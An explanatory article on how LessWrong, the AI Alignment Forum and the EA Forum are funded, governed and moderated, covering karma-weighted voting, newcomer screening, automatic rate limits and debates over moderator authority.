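# Moderation policies and discourse norms on AI safety discussion forums

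## What are these forums and who runs them?

LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) are public websites where researchers, funders, students and hobbyists debate AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Users publish posts, some as long as an academic paper, and comment and vote on what others write. Small teams of moderators decide which newcomers to admit, which posts to put on the main page and whom to ban. Much of the debate about AI safety never appears in journals, so these decisions affect which objections the field's researchers see.

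### Three sites, two operators

LessWrong is the oldest of these forums. According to its FAQ, it grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, and others began writing in 2006. LessWrong followed in 2009. Its stated subject was how to reason well, and AI was an early interest. The EA Forum wiki dates the site's decline from around 2013, when Yudkowsky turned to fan fiction and Scott Alexander, another leading contributor, started his own blog. By 2015 activity was a fraction of what it had been. A full-time team relaunched the site on new code in late 2017, and in 2021 that team became Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Lightcone was still running LessWrong in November 2026, according to the website of Lightcone Commons, its platform for pooling charitable donations.

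Donations pay for LessWrong. In its December 2025 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure put that year's spending on LessWrong and its other projects at about $1.7 million, excluding the conference venue it owns. Advertising on the site would bring in perhaps $40,000 a year. Oliver Habryka, who leads the organization, wrote that it needed about $2 million to continue as before through 2026 and would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026 its donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1.46 million, slightly above that minimum.

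Lightcone's funding comes from private individuals and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking program whose software Lightcone helped build. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, used to support Lightcone but no longer does. Habryka attributes this to political and reputational constraints on its giving. Eli Rose, a grantmaker there, wrote that its main backer had left this area of philanthropy before the staff decided on further funding. LessWrong relies partly on its own regulars, and some of its best-known writers, including Yudkowsky and Alexander, have given to Lightcone or urged others to.

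The LessWrong team also built and runs the AI Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018 and is much more exclusive than LessWrong. (Alignment here means getting powerful AI systems to act in line with human values.) In its 2021 FAQ for the forum, the team counted 50 to 100 members, who could post and comment without review and promote other people's writing to the site. Working on alignment for a living isn't enough to become a member. People usually join only after several existing members are excited about their work. A board of people from the main alignment research organizations, plus some independents, oversees major decisions.

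The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share one codebase and one database. Everything posted on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where people who are not Alignment Forum members can discuss it. An outsider's LessWrong post also appears on the Alignment Forum if a member or administrator thinks it is good enough. LessWrong's rules matter even to people who care only about technical research, because an outsider whom LessWrong turns away also loses the usual route to the Alignment Forum's readers.

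A different organization, the nonprofit Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), runs the EA Forum. The forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, and which counts AI risk among its main causes. It opened in 2014 with posts from an earlier group blog and relaunched in 2018 with a new codebase and a dedicated team, according to the EA Forum wiki's entry *Effective Altruism Forum*. CEA's money has come mostly from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker whose funding Lightcone lost. The wiki's entry *Centre for Effective Altruism* lists over $34.7 million from Open Philanthropy up to August 2022, and nearly $14 million from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the crypto exchange FTX, which collapsed later that year.

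Sarah Cheng ran the EA Forum and its moderation team until the summer of 2026. Cheng's *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026) describes the handover, in which Toby Tremlett took over the Forum and its moderators, and Rory Fenton became interim head of CEA's Online Team. Staff time on the Forum fell from about five full-time positions to about two during 2025, and to a little over one and a half in 2026. Cheng also wrote that drama drew the most engagement and produced the worst comment sections. The hands-off management of 2021 no longer seemed right to Cheng, who had stopped trusting the community to correct itself.

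Lightcone's programmers wrote much of the code behind the EA Forum, which largely explains why voting and moderation work almost the same way there as on LessWrong. In 2026 CEA moved the Forum to a new codebase.

### Why AI safety arguments end up there

Before the Alignment Forum opened, people needed personal contacts to learn the field. Habryka estimates that in 2017 an outsider using only public material needed more than 200 hours to understand alignment research and start contributing, if it was possible at all, and that by 2020 the best LessWrong posts had cut this to 20 or 30 hours. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

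The forums also attract writers because they are fast. The Alignment Forum's founders wanted to provide the services of journals and conferences without the wait, through immediate publication, votes in place of peer review, and links that anyone can open. One LessWrong donor, a former philosophy graduate student, said that a philosophy paper took ten times as long to write as a post, then years to get published and more years to draw a reply from a stranger, while replies on LessWrong came quickly. Critics benefit even more, since many of the researchers they criticize read the site and can answer in the comments.

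Traffic figures don't show much about who those readers are. Google Analytics recorded 4.2 million users and 22 million page views on LessWrong in 2025, nearly twice the previous year's users, though Habryka thinks visits by AI agents inflated the growth about twofold. Surveys by Open Philanthropy are more informative. In 2023 it asked some 350 people, most of them doing work it considered promising on AI safety and other global risks, what had most influenced them to take it up. About 40 put LessWrong among their top four influences, about 45 listed Yudkowsky's own writing, which was counted separately, and about 125 listed 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity. Rose, whose team ran the surveys, warned that they reached only people whom something had already influenced for the better, so they can't measure harm. Rose still called LessWrong and the Alignment Forum the main place on the public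 internet for in-depth discussion of AI safety research agendas.

The forums' ideas may have spread as far as China. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare an international AI summit for the British government, recalled that people he met there grouped the risks of AI much as they are grouped in LessWrong or EA Forum posts, although he did not know how much of the resemblance was due to the forums.

Not everyone thinks the concentration is healthy. One assessor whom Lightcone quoted in its own appeal suspected that posts on LessWrong come at the expense of independent blogs, which reach more people and are less prone to groupthink. The former philosophy student expects the site to matter less from now on because people now discuss advanced AI in so many other places.

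### Karma, votes and the frontpage

Karma is the running total of up and down votes on a post, a comment or a user. It also determines how much a user's own votes count. A click casts a normal vote; holding the button down casts a strong vote, which is worth several ordinary ones, and more the higher the voter's karma. The scale that jimrandomh and others set out on LessWrong is the same as the one in the EA Forum's *Vote strength* entry:

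| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

In November 2025, the average LessWrong post earned about 28 karma, excluding posts from a writing residency that Lightcone was hosting. A strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma adds or removes 10 points, so one strong downvote from that user cancels the normal upvotes of ten newcomers.

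Users disagree about whether weighted voting is a good idea. In an EA Forum discussion called *Vote power should scale with karma*, one participant accepted the principle but thought the gap between a newcomer's 2 points and a veteran's 8 was too wide, having seen a couple of heavy downvotes bury reasonable comments in threads on animal welfare. Another replied that weighted votes help keep moderation sustainable and that posts with negative scores mostly deserve them. The assessor who worried about groupthink wants LessWrong to abolish weighted voting. It is hard to settle the disagreement by looking at buried posts, because the people judging whether a post deserved its score tend to be the people whose votes set it.

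Agreement votes partly address the problem by letting readers vote separately on whether a comment is worth seeing and whether it is correct. Only the first vote changes karma, according to the EA Forum's explanation of the feature, which the LessWrong team invented. A reader can therefore push an objection up the page while marking it wrong, though readers may still let one judgment influence the other.

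The EA Forum's guide to norms, which Lizka Vaintrob began and other staff have since revised, has firm rules on voting abuse. Moderators will almost certainly ban a user who mass-downvotes another person's writing because of who wrote it, or who votes on the same post from several accounts. Under the guide, users should not ask friends or colleagues for votes, and asking them to downvote criticism of one's own work is worse than asking for upvotes. Votes are normally private even from administrators, but moderators may look them up if they suspect abuse. One user reported being warned for voting too often on another person's comments, and said the votes came from reading those comments to understand their author. LessWrong has enforced a similar rule for years. Its *LW Moderation* index includes an announcement from about 2014 that the user Eugine_Nier was banned for harassment by mass downvoting.

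The frontpage is the main list of posts, which all visitors see. A post with personal blog status stays on the site but is not promoted to that list. On the EA Forum, such a post still appears on its author's profile, on topic pages and in the complete list of posts, but readers with the default settings will not see it on the frontpage.

### What moderators can do

From mildest to harshest, the measures are these:

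1. Comment: a moderator replies in the thread to calm it down or to point out a norm.
2. Warning: a moderator tells a user, in public or in private, that more of the same will have consequences.
3. Demotion from the frontpage: a moderator gives a post personal blog status, so that it keeps its address and its comments but loses the readers who look only at the main list.
4. Rate limit: the site caps how many posts or comments the user may publish in a given time.
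5. Thread ban or author ban: a thread ban shuts a user out of the comments under one post. An author ban shuts a user out of all of one author's posts, and here the author makes the decision.
6. Temporary ban: the user can't post or comment anywhere on the site until a set date.
7. Permanent ban: the same, for good.

The author ban is unusual in this list because it gives a moderator's power to someone who may be taking part in the argument. It began on LessWrong, and the EA Forum later gave authors similar control over their own posts, according to a developer's reply under the EA Forum's *How to use the Forum*.

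Moderators can also take down individual posts and comments. When they do this on the EA Forum, they tell the author and are open to discussing whether a revised version would be acceptable. Penalties there apply to the person, not the account, so a user banned under a pseudonym is not allowed to continue under a real name. The Forum's moderators describe themselves as "pretty light on moderation". At LessWrong, Habryka called moderation the central theme of the team's non-programming work in 2025, and he announces the site's most prominent bans himself.

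### Posting for the first time

A newcomer to the EA Forum can post, comment and vote with no karma. Their first post generally stays off the frontpage until an administrator has checked that it is not spam and does not break the norms. Editing the Forum's wiki requires 10 karma, and adding a co-author to a post requires 100.

On LessWrong the check comes earlier, with a moderator reading a newcomer's first post or comment before it appears. Rejected submissions can end up on a public page. The volume of new content more than tripled in 2025, and much of it was AI-written text that broke the site's rules. The team rebuilt its review software, which cut processing time by about 40 percent. Lightcone says it worries about missing a real person who might have become a valuable contributor.

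Non-members who try to post on the Alignment Forum see a notice about submissions. Their submission enters a queue, and they get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if it is rejected. Meanwhile, the submission is published on LessWrong, where it stays even if the Alignment Forum rejects it.

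## Why do the forums moderate strictly?

In LessWrong's first year, Yudkowsky argued that forums die when they ban as few people as possible, and the people who later rebuilt the site drew on his argument. A forum that wants to hear from its critics still has a reason to ban few people.

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* starts with a forum that people join because the discussion is good. Then someone joins whose posts lower the level of discussion, whom Yudkowsky calls a fool. The damage is worse if the fool writes just well enough that regulars feel they have to reply, because the replies take over the conversation. The regulars stay at first because they have already invested in the forum, but it attracts fewer good newcomers. A second fool arrives, the two talk to each other, and some old members leave. These members have the highest standards and the best alternatives,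 so their departure lowers the level further and gives the next-best members a reason to follow.

No single fool does much harm, so at every stage a ban looks like an overreaction and communities put it off. Yudkowsky blames this delay partly on a horror of censorship learned at universities, where high fees and fear of bad grades already keep troublemakers out, and partly on an egalitarian instinct against letting anyone become chief. Members who distrust each other treat a moderator's action as an attempted coup. But people can leave a forum whenever it stops being fun, so a moderator who waits for undeniable proof has waited too long. Yudkowsky therefore supports moderators by default, even when they are his political opponents, and thinks a community whose moderators really are abusive is probably not worth saving.

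On LessWrong, Yudkowsky wanted ordinary members to do much of this work by voting. He told readers who wanted to downvote a comment but worried that they merely disagreed with it that nine times out of ten the comment really was bad. That figure is a guess, and the remaining tenth would mostly be good comments that readers disagreed with, so the mistakes would fall mostly on dissenters. He described the worst kind of fool as one articulate enough that regulars feel obliged to correct them, but this also fits a critic whom the regulars wrongly think is mistaken. Yudkowsky considers the harm of putting up with fools without considering the harm of driving out such critics.

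### Did LessWrong decay this way?

Yudkowsky's evidence was his experience of watching rationalist communities die because they trusted their moderators too little, and he offered no data. LessWrong's decline before its 2017 relaunch is the obvious test of his explanation, but people who were there disagree about what caused it.

In November 2016 Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, published *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*. One commenter said LessWrong had done essentially nothing about a wave of new users who wanted to debate philosophy without reading the Sequences, Yudkowsky's founding essays. This person had almost stopped commenting because it no longer felt rewarding. Another commenter thought the damage came from regulars brushing newcomers off. Regulars told people with objections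 to read the Sequences, where they often found the same objection already raised in the comments and left unanswered. This commenter believed that such replies, and silent downvotes, were why outsiders thought LessWrong was a cult.

There was also a long fight over voting. In a November 2013 post listed in LessWrong's index of moderation posts, the user ialdabaoth asked whoever kept downvoting ialdabaoth's posts in bulk to negotiate peace. After Eugine_Nier was banned in 2014 for this kind of harassment, the moderator Kaj_Sotala published a post about future cases whose title ended "I don't want to deal with this stuff". By December a user was asking whether Nier was evading the ban. Moderators banned three more accounts in the winter of 2015–16, and according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, the site temporarily switched off downvoting in December 2016. Yudkowsky had warned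 about reluctant moderators facing persistent abusers, but this abuse was carried out through downvotes, which he had urged members to use without hesitating.

Scott Alexander mentioned weak moderation too, but most of the causes he gave for LessWrong's decline were unrelated to it. Yudkowsky had been able to make decision theory, metaphysics and self-help feel like parts of one subject. When other people wrote about them, readers wondered why they were reading about things that didn't interest them. Readers complained that careful writers were boring and adventurous ones were cranks. The best writers moved to their own blogs. LessWrong got a reputation as a place where only beginners posted, which kept everyone else away.

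A commenter on Salamon's post said the more basic problem was that nobody knew who owned the site or who was in charge. Habryka, who led the relaunch, agreed. He thought any online platform would decline without someone who had the authority, motivation and resources to fix problems.

The order of events doesn't fit Yudkowsky's account very well either. He and Alexander left around 2013, and their leaving looks more like a cause of the decline than a result of it. The explanations above don't include fools driving them out. The commenter who complained about ownership said that LessWrong's rule against discussing politics was one of Alexander's reasons for leaving. If so, strictness helped drive away one of the site's best writers.

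It is unclear how much moderation contributed to the site's recovery after 2017, because so much changed at once. Habryka, Ben Pace and Matthew Graves announced in *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* that they wanted a modern codebase and "an effective moderation system", and Habryka and Pace were already working on the project full-time. Any of these changes could have brought people back.

When people in this debate bring in other communities, they mostly tell stories. In *On Forum Moderation*, Piolat (2019) recalled killing a forum by refusing to ban a friend who attacked every newcomer, though experienced people had urged a ban. A LessWrong commenter had instead seen communities ruined by members who downvoted whoever disagreed with them and by moderators who used their power to help friends. Both kinds of failure presumably happen, and stories can't show which is more common. Yudkowsky's essay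 is only about the chaos that results when members have too much freedom. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, quoted in Reagle's course notes *Online Moderation*, also describes the opposite danger, comparing moderation to a tightrope with chaos on one side and sterility, caused by too much moderator control, on the other.

### One conversation or many islands

Salamon's own concern in 2016 was that the community had scattered. She believed that the world was in serious danger and that this small community had a real chance of helping, but only if its members built on each other's thinking about AI safety and much else. For that they needed what she called a single conversation, in which people shared a vocabulary and a set of posts that everyone could be assumed to have read. They could rely on arguments that others had already tested, and if someone pointed out an error, the others would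 either take it into account or reply. By then, good writing was spread over many blogs and social networks, and a writer could ignore a strong objection without anyone noticing.

Habryka quoted this argument at length in his September 2017 plan for the relaunch. He wanted the site to have a canon, and anyone who made a strong enough case against part of it should be able to get that part changed. He also expected many naive posts, which he compared to the bad ideas undergraduates have to work through before they can contribute, and he didn't want to stop people from writing them. New posts would appear only on their author's own page until moderators or high-karma users promoted them. This was milder than Yudkowsky's remedy because weak writers could still post, though fewer people would read them.

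Scott Alexander was meanwhile running his own blog, Slate Star Codex, under a rule he set out in 2014 in *The Comment Policy Is “Victorian Sufi Buddha Lite”* and later proposed for another forum. The rule adapts an old saying that people should speak only if their words are true, necessary and kind. Alexander required any two of the three, so a harsh comment could stay up if it was true and necessary, and a kind and accurate one didn't need to be necessary. Yudkowsky wanted members to judge whether a person was making the place worse. Alexander's rule applies to one comment at a time, which gives an unpopular critic a better chance, though someone still has to decide what is true and what is necessary.

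Alexander also supplied the idea that LessWrong later used to justify letting authors set their own rules. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a political essay, he argues that liberal societies let people do what they like unless it harms others, but harm can be indirect. A tobacco advertisement, for example, harms nobody directly but leads more people to smoke. If the government may act against indirect harms, every group will say that its opponents' way of life is harmful, and the groups will again fight over whose values to enforce.

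Alexander's solution is a thought experiment in which a wizard reveals a chain of empty islands. Like-minded people settle each one under their own charter, as strict or lax as they like. A small central government stops the islands from attacking each other, handles cross-border problems such as pollution, and lets each island choose how much it hears from the others. Above all, it guarantees that anyone can leave, because nothing within an island stops the majority from oppressing everyone else. It provides free transport and teaches every child about the other islands, and its capital has promised to admit anyone who wants to come.

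In *Meta-tations on Moderation*, Raymond Arnold (2018), a member of the LessWrong team, applied this to the site. He thought much of the community's recent progress had taken place in private documents, Facebook threads and unrecorded conversations. People preferred these to LessWrong because comments there often felt nitpicky and pointless. Commenters attacked parts of an idea that didn't matter, or made the author defend the basics again. Arnold conceded that moderators could abuse their power and turn the site into an echo chamber, but he thought sites more often drove intelligent people away by being boring, pedantic or frustrating. Letting authors delete comments makes some commenters stop speaking, but without that power some authors stop writing or write somewhere private.

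Arnold's solution, which he called Public Archipelago, let authors control the discussion of their own posts while keeping everything public and on one site. (People disagree about whether authors should have the power to shut out critics.) Blocked critics could still read the post and write their own in reply. They would have to attract readers for it, which Arnold saw as an advantage because it would reward good criticism over fast criticism. He admitted that people who read only the original post might think its ideas were more widely accepted than they were.

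As evidence that critics could get a hearing this way, Arnold pointed to a critical post by Holden Karnofsky about the Singularity Institute, the AI safety organization that Yudkowsky co-founded. It was among the most upvoted posts in the site's history. But Karnofsky was already well known as a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, so his success doesn't show how a stranger's criticism would be received. Arnold also quoted Karnofsky's doubts about public criticism. After nearly a decade of publishing detailed reasoning, Karnofsky could hardly think of a case where a public comment from an unexpected source had changed his organization's views. He said the useful criticism came from a few people who followed the work closely. If that is typical, authors lose little by blocking strangers. But it could also mean that people in the field have learned to listen mainly to people they know.

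These ideas lead to different outcomes for the same critic. Suppose someone thinks a popular series of posts about AI risk rests on a false premise, and says so under every installment. Salamon's single conversation requires the regulars to answer, since otherwise everyone keeps building on a mistake. Under Arnold's scheme, the author can shut out the critic, who then has to write a separate post that the author's readers may never see. If members follow Yudkowsky and decide that the critic is a fool, they downvote the comments and the moderators eventually ban the critic. On LessWrong, the site's moderators have to choose between these outcomes.

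### Who gave the moderators their authority?

Commenters on Salamon's 2016 post wanted to appoint a "benevolent dictator for life" to rescue the site, and many of them backed Graves, who posts as Vaniver. One asked who had the power to appoint him. Salamon offered to talk to the people who controlled the site, including Yudkowsky. Another commenter observed that a community could give someone the power but could only hope they would use it benevolently. A third thought such dictators don't depend on anyone's consent, because members who dislike them can leave. Habryka's 2017 plan did let users with at least 1,000 karma vote on whether the new version would take over the LessWrong address. If they voted no, the old site would probably become an archive.

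In May 2023 Ruby, who then led the LessWrong team at Lightcone Infrastructure, described the team's view of its mandate in *Thoughts on LessWrong norms, the Art of Discourse, and moderator mandate*. Ruby wrote that there is an "Art of Discourse", meaning ways of communicating that more reliably lead people to true beliefs, and that a community can't make its norms lead to truth just by choosing them. Moderators try to work out what the art requires and act on their own understanding of it. Written rules only approximate that understanding, so a moderator may act against conduct that no rule mentions.

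Ruby first called this "Rule of Man", then reworded it as a hybrid of that and the rule of law. Proper law would need more work than the site could manage, and without it moderators could deal with new cases by asking whether something seemed good. But moderators might make bad calls, or be biased or corrupt, so Ruby wanted them to act in public where practical. They would also give weight to people whose judgment they respected, such as Yudkowsky and Alexander, and to core contributors who disagreed with them. Others can complain, but under the statement, moderators don't have to give their complaints any particular weight.

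One commenter replied that without a rule to appeal to, nobody could show that a moderator had made a mistake. Ruby answered that users could appeal to the Art of Discourse itself and tell the moderators they had misunderstood it. Another commenter objected that inquisitors had also sincerely believed they were serving a higher standard. Law protects people because it limits what the powerful may do, however good their intentions. A third participant thought a forum should aim for a lower standard of justice than a country, closer to that of an American company, which can fire someone who has broken no explicit rule. I think the two sides differ over what standard of justice a forum should meet.

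Zack M. Davis, the author of more than 100 LessWrong posts, raised a more basic objection after Habryka banned the user Said Achmiz in 2025. In *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, Davis (2026) argued that the relaunch team had gained authority over a shared culture by holding the "database creds", the passwords to the site, not by persuading anyone with its writing. Davis saw some merit in the view that people who build and maintain a website may run it as they like. But Habryka had also described LessWrong as an important cultural institution that he had inherited. Salamon's argument for bringing everyone back together only works if everyone can come back. Davis thought the team shouldn't claim to run the community's common meeting place and then, when challenged, say that it is a private website and people can go elsewhere.

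Habryka said he felt comfortable running the site with few checks on his power because people can go elsewhere. This defense weakens as the site succeeds. If LessWrong becomes the single conversation that Salamon wanted, a banned critic can still publish elsewhere but loses most of the readers the criticism was for. In Alexander's archipelago, someone who leaves one island can always move to the capital. LessWrong has no equivalent, because a site-wide ban covers every author's posts.

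One person who replied to Davis thought the team had earned its authority by keeping the site alive and running it well, and expected most replacements to be much worse. Davis, who still posts there, wouldn't say that the relaunch had been a mistake. But a team can run a forum without controlling its moderation. The administrator of Data Secrets Lox, a separate forum, holds all its passwords but has given up every moderating power except deleting illegal content, and its moderators can suspend the administrator. If the LessWrong team did the same, it would still have to raise the money and maintain the code for a site whose culture it no longer controlled.

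## How are newcomers screened and rate-limited?

In spring 2023, unusually many people joined LessWrong to talk about AI. Yudkowsky had just published an essay in *Time* calling for a shutdown of advanced AI development, and AI was widely in the news. In April the LessWrong team announced tighter moderation in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, because many newcomers cared about AI but not especially about the site's standards of reasoning. Newcomers would need a few karma points to vote, and their comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. Moderators would also review whether existing users' contributions made the site better.

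The team compared LessWrong to a university. Habryka had made the same comparison in 2017 to defend naive posts, but the team now stressed that universities don't admit everyone.

That month Ruby described the change using a scale from level 0, which was spam, to level 7, the work of the very top researchers. Until then moderators had approved anything from level 2 up, meaning that it was reasonably well written or at least earnest, though they often downvoted it as well. Ruby now expected to require something between 2.5 and 4, and a threshold of 4 would exclude beginners' questions. Ruby reasoned that moderators will always misjudge some submissions, so they have to choose between letting in more bad ones and turning away more good ones. A site with few newcomers can absorb some bad posts, but if ten times as many people arrive, it may have to turn away more good ones. Later in 2023 Arnold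 wrote that the surge had died down but that he expected more like it, and the stricter system stayed.

### What happens to a first submission

After approving a newcomer's first post or comment, moderators keep an eye on the next few, as Ruby's *New User's Guide to LessWrong* (2023) explains. The software also flags users for another look if their karma goes negative or readers downvote several of their submissions in a row. To reject a submission, a moderator ticks one or more standard reasons, each of which sends the author a longer explanation, and often writes a personal message as well. In *Rejected Content Section* (2023), Ruby listed some of the reasons:

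- Weak or introductory AI content, with no new point or evidence and nothing that builds on earlier discussion.
- Ignoring earlier discussion. The author hasn't dealt with arguments that most LessWrong readers know, or attacks a position without making clear who holds it.
- Missing the basics of rationality, such as making predictions, defining terms and expressing uncertainty.
- No clear introduction, so that the moderator can't tell what a long post is for.
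- Muddled reasoning, for example strange premises without any defense, or a complete misunderstanding of how language models work.
- A post copied from the author's own blog that isn't aimed at LessWrong's readers.
- Gratuitous offense, for which the whole explanation is "Yo, c'mon."

Moderators now also reject posts as AI-generated. In the notice on one of these posts, *Is Intelligence a Process Rather Than an Entity*, they told its author that LessWrong has "a particularly high bar for content from new users".

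The requirement to deal with earlier discussion matters most to critics. In a draft FAQ for rejected authors, the team acknowledged that LessWrong's core readings ran to more than half a million words, so a newcomer might have missed a lot. Some people had come from the *Time* article to call the community doomsday cultists. One moderator thought this a fairly reasonable view for someone who had only just tuned in, but said that so many people had expressed it that repeating it added nothing, and that anyone arguing it on LessWrong would have to engage with the detailed arguments. A commenter asked the team to make clear that newcomers could still challenge basic assumptions, as distinct from repeating the suggestion that people could just unplug a dangerous AI. A moderator replied that this was already the draft's intended meaning. The team also advised critics to attack the reasons behind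 a common view as well as the view itself, and said this would probably earn them upvotes.

The moderator recommended that people whose AI posts had fallen short do about 16 hours of background reading and then think seriously about one open question for four hours. The moderator was happy to lose anyone who seemed confused and wouldn't put in the 20 hours. That is a modest commitment for someone who hopes to work on AI safety, but an expert in another field who has noticed one real mistake has much less reason to spend that time and may not bother to point the mistake out.

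Some other subjects get extra scrutiny in a first post. One is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help create it. The moderator's impression was that such ideas attract people who are looking for something to be anxious about. Another is requests for help with depression or a mysterious illness. The moderator felt bad about discouraging these, but the site didn't have the resources to handle them. Long manifestos and fiction also do badly. Arnold couldn't tell from the first few paragraphs whether a story was any good and didn't have time to read it all, so he wanted newcomers to publish something easier to judge first. Ruby was somewhat more open to fiction.

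Newcomers get mixed messages about how hard it is to meet the moderators' standards. Ruby's guide sets particularly high standards for AI posts, but it also says that in many ways "the bar isn't that high" and that commenters shouldn't stress about it. The moderator who gave the reading advice compared a first post to an admissions essay. The messages differ partly because moderators judge long posts about AI more strictly than short comments, and apply a much lower bar in open threads, where anyone can ask a beginner's question.

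Ruby favored rejecting weak posts over leaving readers to downvote them, because many people would have to waste time on a weak post first, and it would still turn up in search results and lists of posts. Ruby also thought rejection was kinder, since the newcomer gets some feedback from a moderator instead of a pile of downvotes. At least one newcomer, whose first posts had been downvoted, agreed and wrote that a clear rejection would have been better than "a death by a thousand cuts". But a downvoted post stays on the site, where someone can find it and answer it, while a rejected one goes to a separate public page that far fewer people are likely to read.

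It is hard to say how many good submissions moderators reject. One reader who looked through the early rejections found an article in Chinese, a video message to Yudkowsky and an account of hearing voices at night, and came away with more respect for the moderators. The reader found the beginners' questions and amateur fiction harder to judge. A newcomer whose post LessWrong rejected in 2023 raised this on the EA Forum in *Issue with AI alignment* (2023), where someone replied that the post seemed scattered. These examples suggest that moderators get the clear cases right. Ruby admitted to mistakes that other people had caught and assumed there were others that nobody had caught.

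### The automatic limits

Moderators first set rate limits by hand. In spring 2023, if a fairly new user averaged less than 1.5 karma per comment over their last 20 comments, a moderator read those comments and, if they seemed poor, limited the user to one comment a day. One person under this limit pointed out that a new account would have had more freedom. In a comment under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a team member proposed starting everyone at one comment a day and one post a week. The team adopted milder rules, which Arnold designed and published in June 2023 in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*.

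The rate limits depend on four numbers. Total karma is all the karma the user has ever received. Recent karma is the net score of the user's last 20 posts and comments, excluding the user's votes for their own work. Last month's karma is the part of recent karma that comes from items published in the past 30 days. The fourth number is how many different people have downvoted the user's recent writing, which is counted so that one angry reader or a small clique can't have too much effect.

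This is the list as of January 2025, which was still the same in August 2026:

| If the user has | The limit is | And only if |
|---|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | 3 comments a day, 2 posts a week | |
| Total karma of −1 or less | 1 comment a day, 1 post every 2 weeks | |
| Recent karma of 1 or less | 3 comments a day | total karma is below 2,000 |
| Recent karma of −1 or less | 1 comment an hour | 3 or more downvoters |
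| Recent karma of −5 or less | 1 comment a day | 4 or more downvoters |
| Recent karma of −15 or less | 1 comment every 3 days | 4 or more downvoters, total karma of 500 or less |
| Last month's karma of −30 or less | 1 comment a week | 5 or more downvoters, total karma of −1 or less |
| Recent karma of −15 or less | 1 post a week | 4 or more downvoters |
| Recent karma of −30 or less | 1 post every 2 weeks | 5 or more downvoters, total karma of −1 or less |
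| Recent karma of −45 or less | 1 post every 3 weeks | the same |
| Recent karma of −60 or less | 1 post every 4 weeks | the same |
| A last post at −15 or less | 1 post a week | 4 downvoters |
| A last post at −45 or less | 1 post every 3 weeks | 5 downvoters |

Arnold compared the cap on newcomers with negative karma to a spam filter. He apologized that it would sometimes catch people who had posted in good faith, but said they could try again the next day. The weekly comment limit uses only last month's karma because someone allowed one comment a week would otherwise need months to replace 20 old comments.

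The rules also differ on whether a limited user may reply under their own posts. In *The commenting restrictions on LessWrong seem bad* (2023), an author complained of being unable to answer commenters there. Arnold replied that only two of the eight commenting limits had applied to a user's own posts, that this had confused people, and that he had just removed both. But the 2025 list applies the two limits based on total karma, and the limit of one comment an hour, to comments on one's own posts. Either the team brought them back or nobody corrected the list. This matters to critics because an author who can't reply under their own post can't defend it while people are still reading.

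### A worked example

Suppose someone has written eighteen comments in quiet threads, each with a score of +2, and then takes an unpopular side in a heated argument, where two of their comments end up at −19 each. Their recent karma is 18 × 2 − 2 × 19 = −2. Two users could produce both of the low scores, because strong downvotes from one user with 25,000 karma and another with 10,000 add up to −19.

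On the published list, a writer with a recent karma of −2 may post up to three comments a day, because that score is below 1. It is also below −1, so the writer is limited to one comment an hour as well if at least three people have downvoted them. Limits on posts start at −15, so none applies. One more strong downvote from a user with only 100 karma would subtract 3 points, bringing the total to −5. With four downvoters, the writer would then be limited to one comment a day.

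This applies to someone with, say, 300 karma from earlier writing. A veteran with more than 2,000 karma would face only the hourly limit. If the 20 comments are the person's only writing, their total karma is also −2, and they are limited to one comment a day and one post every two weeks, no matter how few people downvoted them.

Arnold later added a note restricting the escalating limits to users with negative karma. He wanted them to apply only where a moderator would otherwise have considered a temporary ban, and said the team's measure of downvotes wasn't good enough to avoid limiting the wrong people. The writer with 300 karma and the veteran can therefore both comment freely, but the newcomer's limit is unchanged.

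But the list doesn't fully match the note. The limit of one comment every three days applies to people with up to 500 total karma, a ceiling that would be unnecessary if the limit applied only to people below zero. About a year after the January 2025 update, a user who seemed to meet none of the published criteria reported a one-day limit. The user traced it to a rule on LessWrong's moderation page that allowed only three comments a day unless the last 20 items had a net karma of at least 2. A moderator who checked found no limit on the account at the time. The writer with 300 karma would therefore probably still be limited to three comments a day.

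### The limits of April 2024

In spring 2024 moderators also limited a batch of users by hand, many of them longtime members. They were testing a rule that flagged anyone who had received about five downvotes from users with over 1,000 karma, on comments from the past year that were already below zero. Habryka and another moderator, kave, reviewed the flagged users and limited about 60% of them. Kave didn't think the rule had "an amazing track record so far".

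This means the moderators disagreed with roughly four in ten of the flags. The automatic limits use different thresholds, so the figure doesn't apply to them directly, but it suggests how often downvotes, even from experienced users, fall on someone the moderators would rather leave alone. Nobody reviews the automatic limits in this way before they take effect.

One rate-limited user read the comments of more than a dozen others to work out why they had been limited. Many were very worried about AI risk, so the user no longer thought, as they had expected to, that moderators were punishing people for their opinions on AI. Several had averaged more than 2 karma per comment, and in some cases the only explanation the user could find was a single comment with a very low score. Nearly all seemed to be making a sincere effort, and they had received no explanation when they tried to comment.

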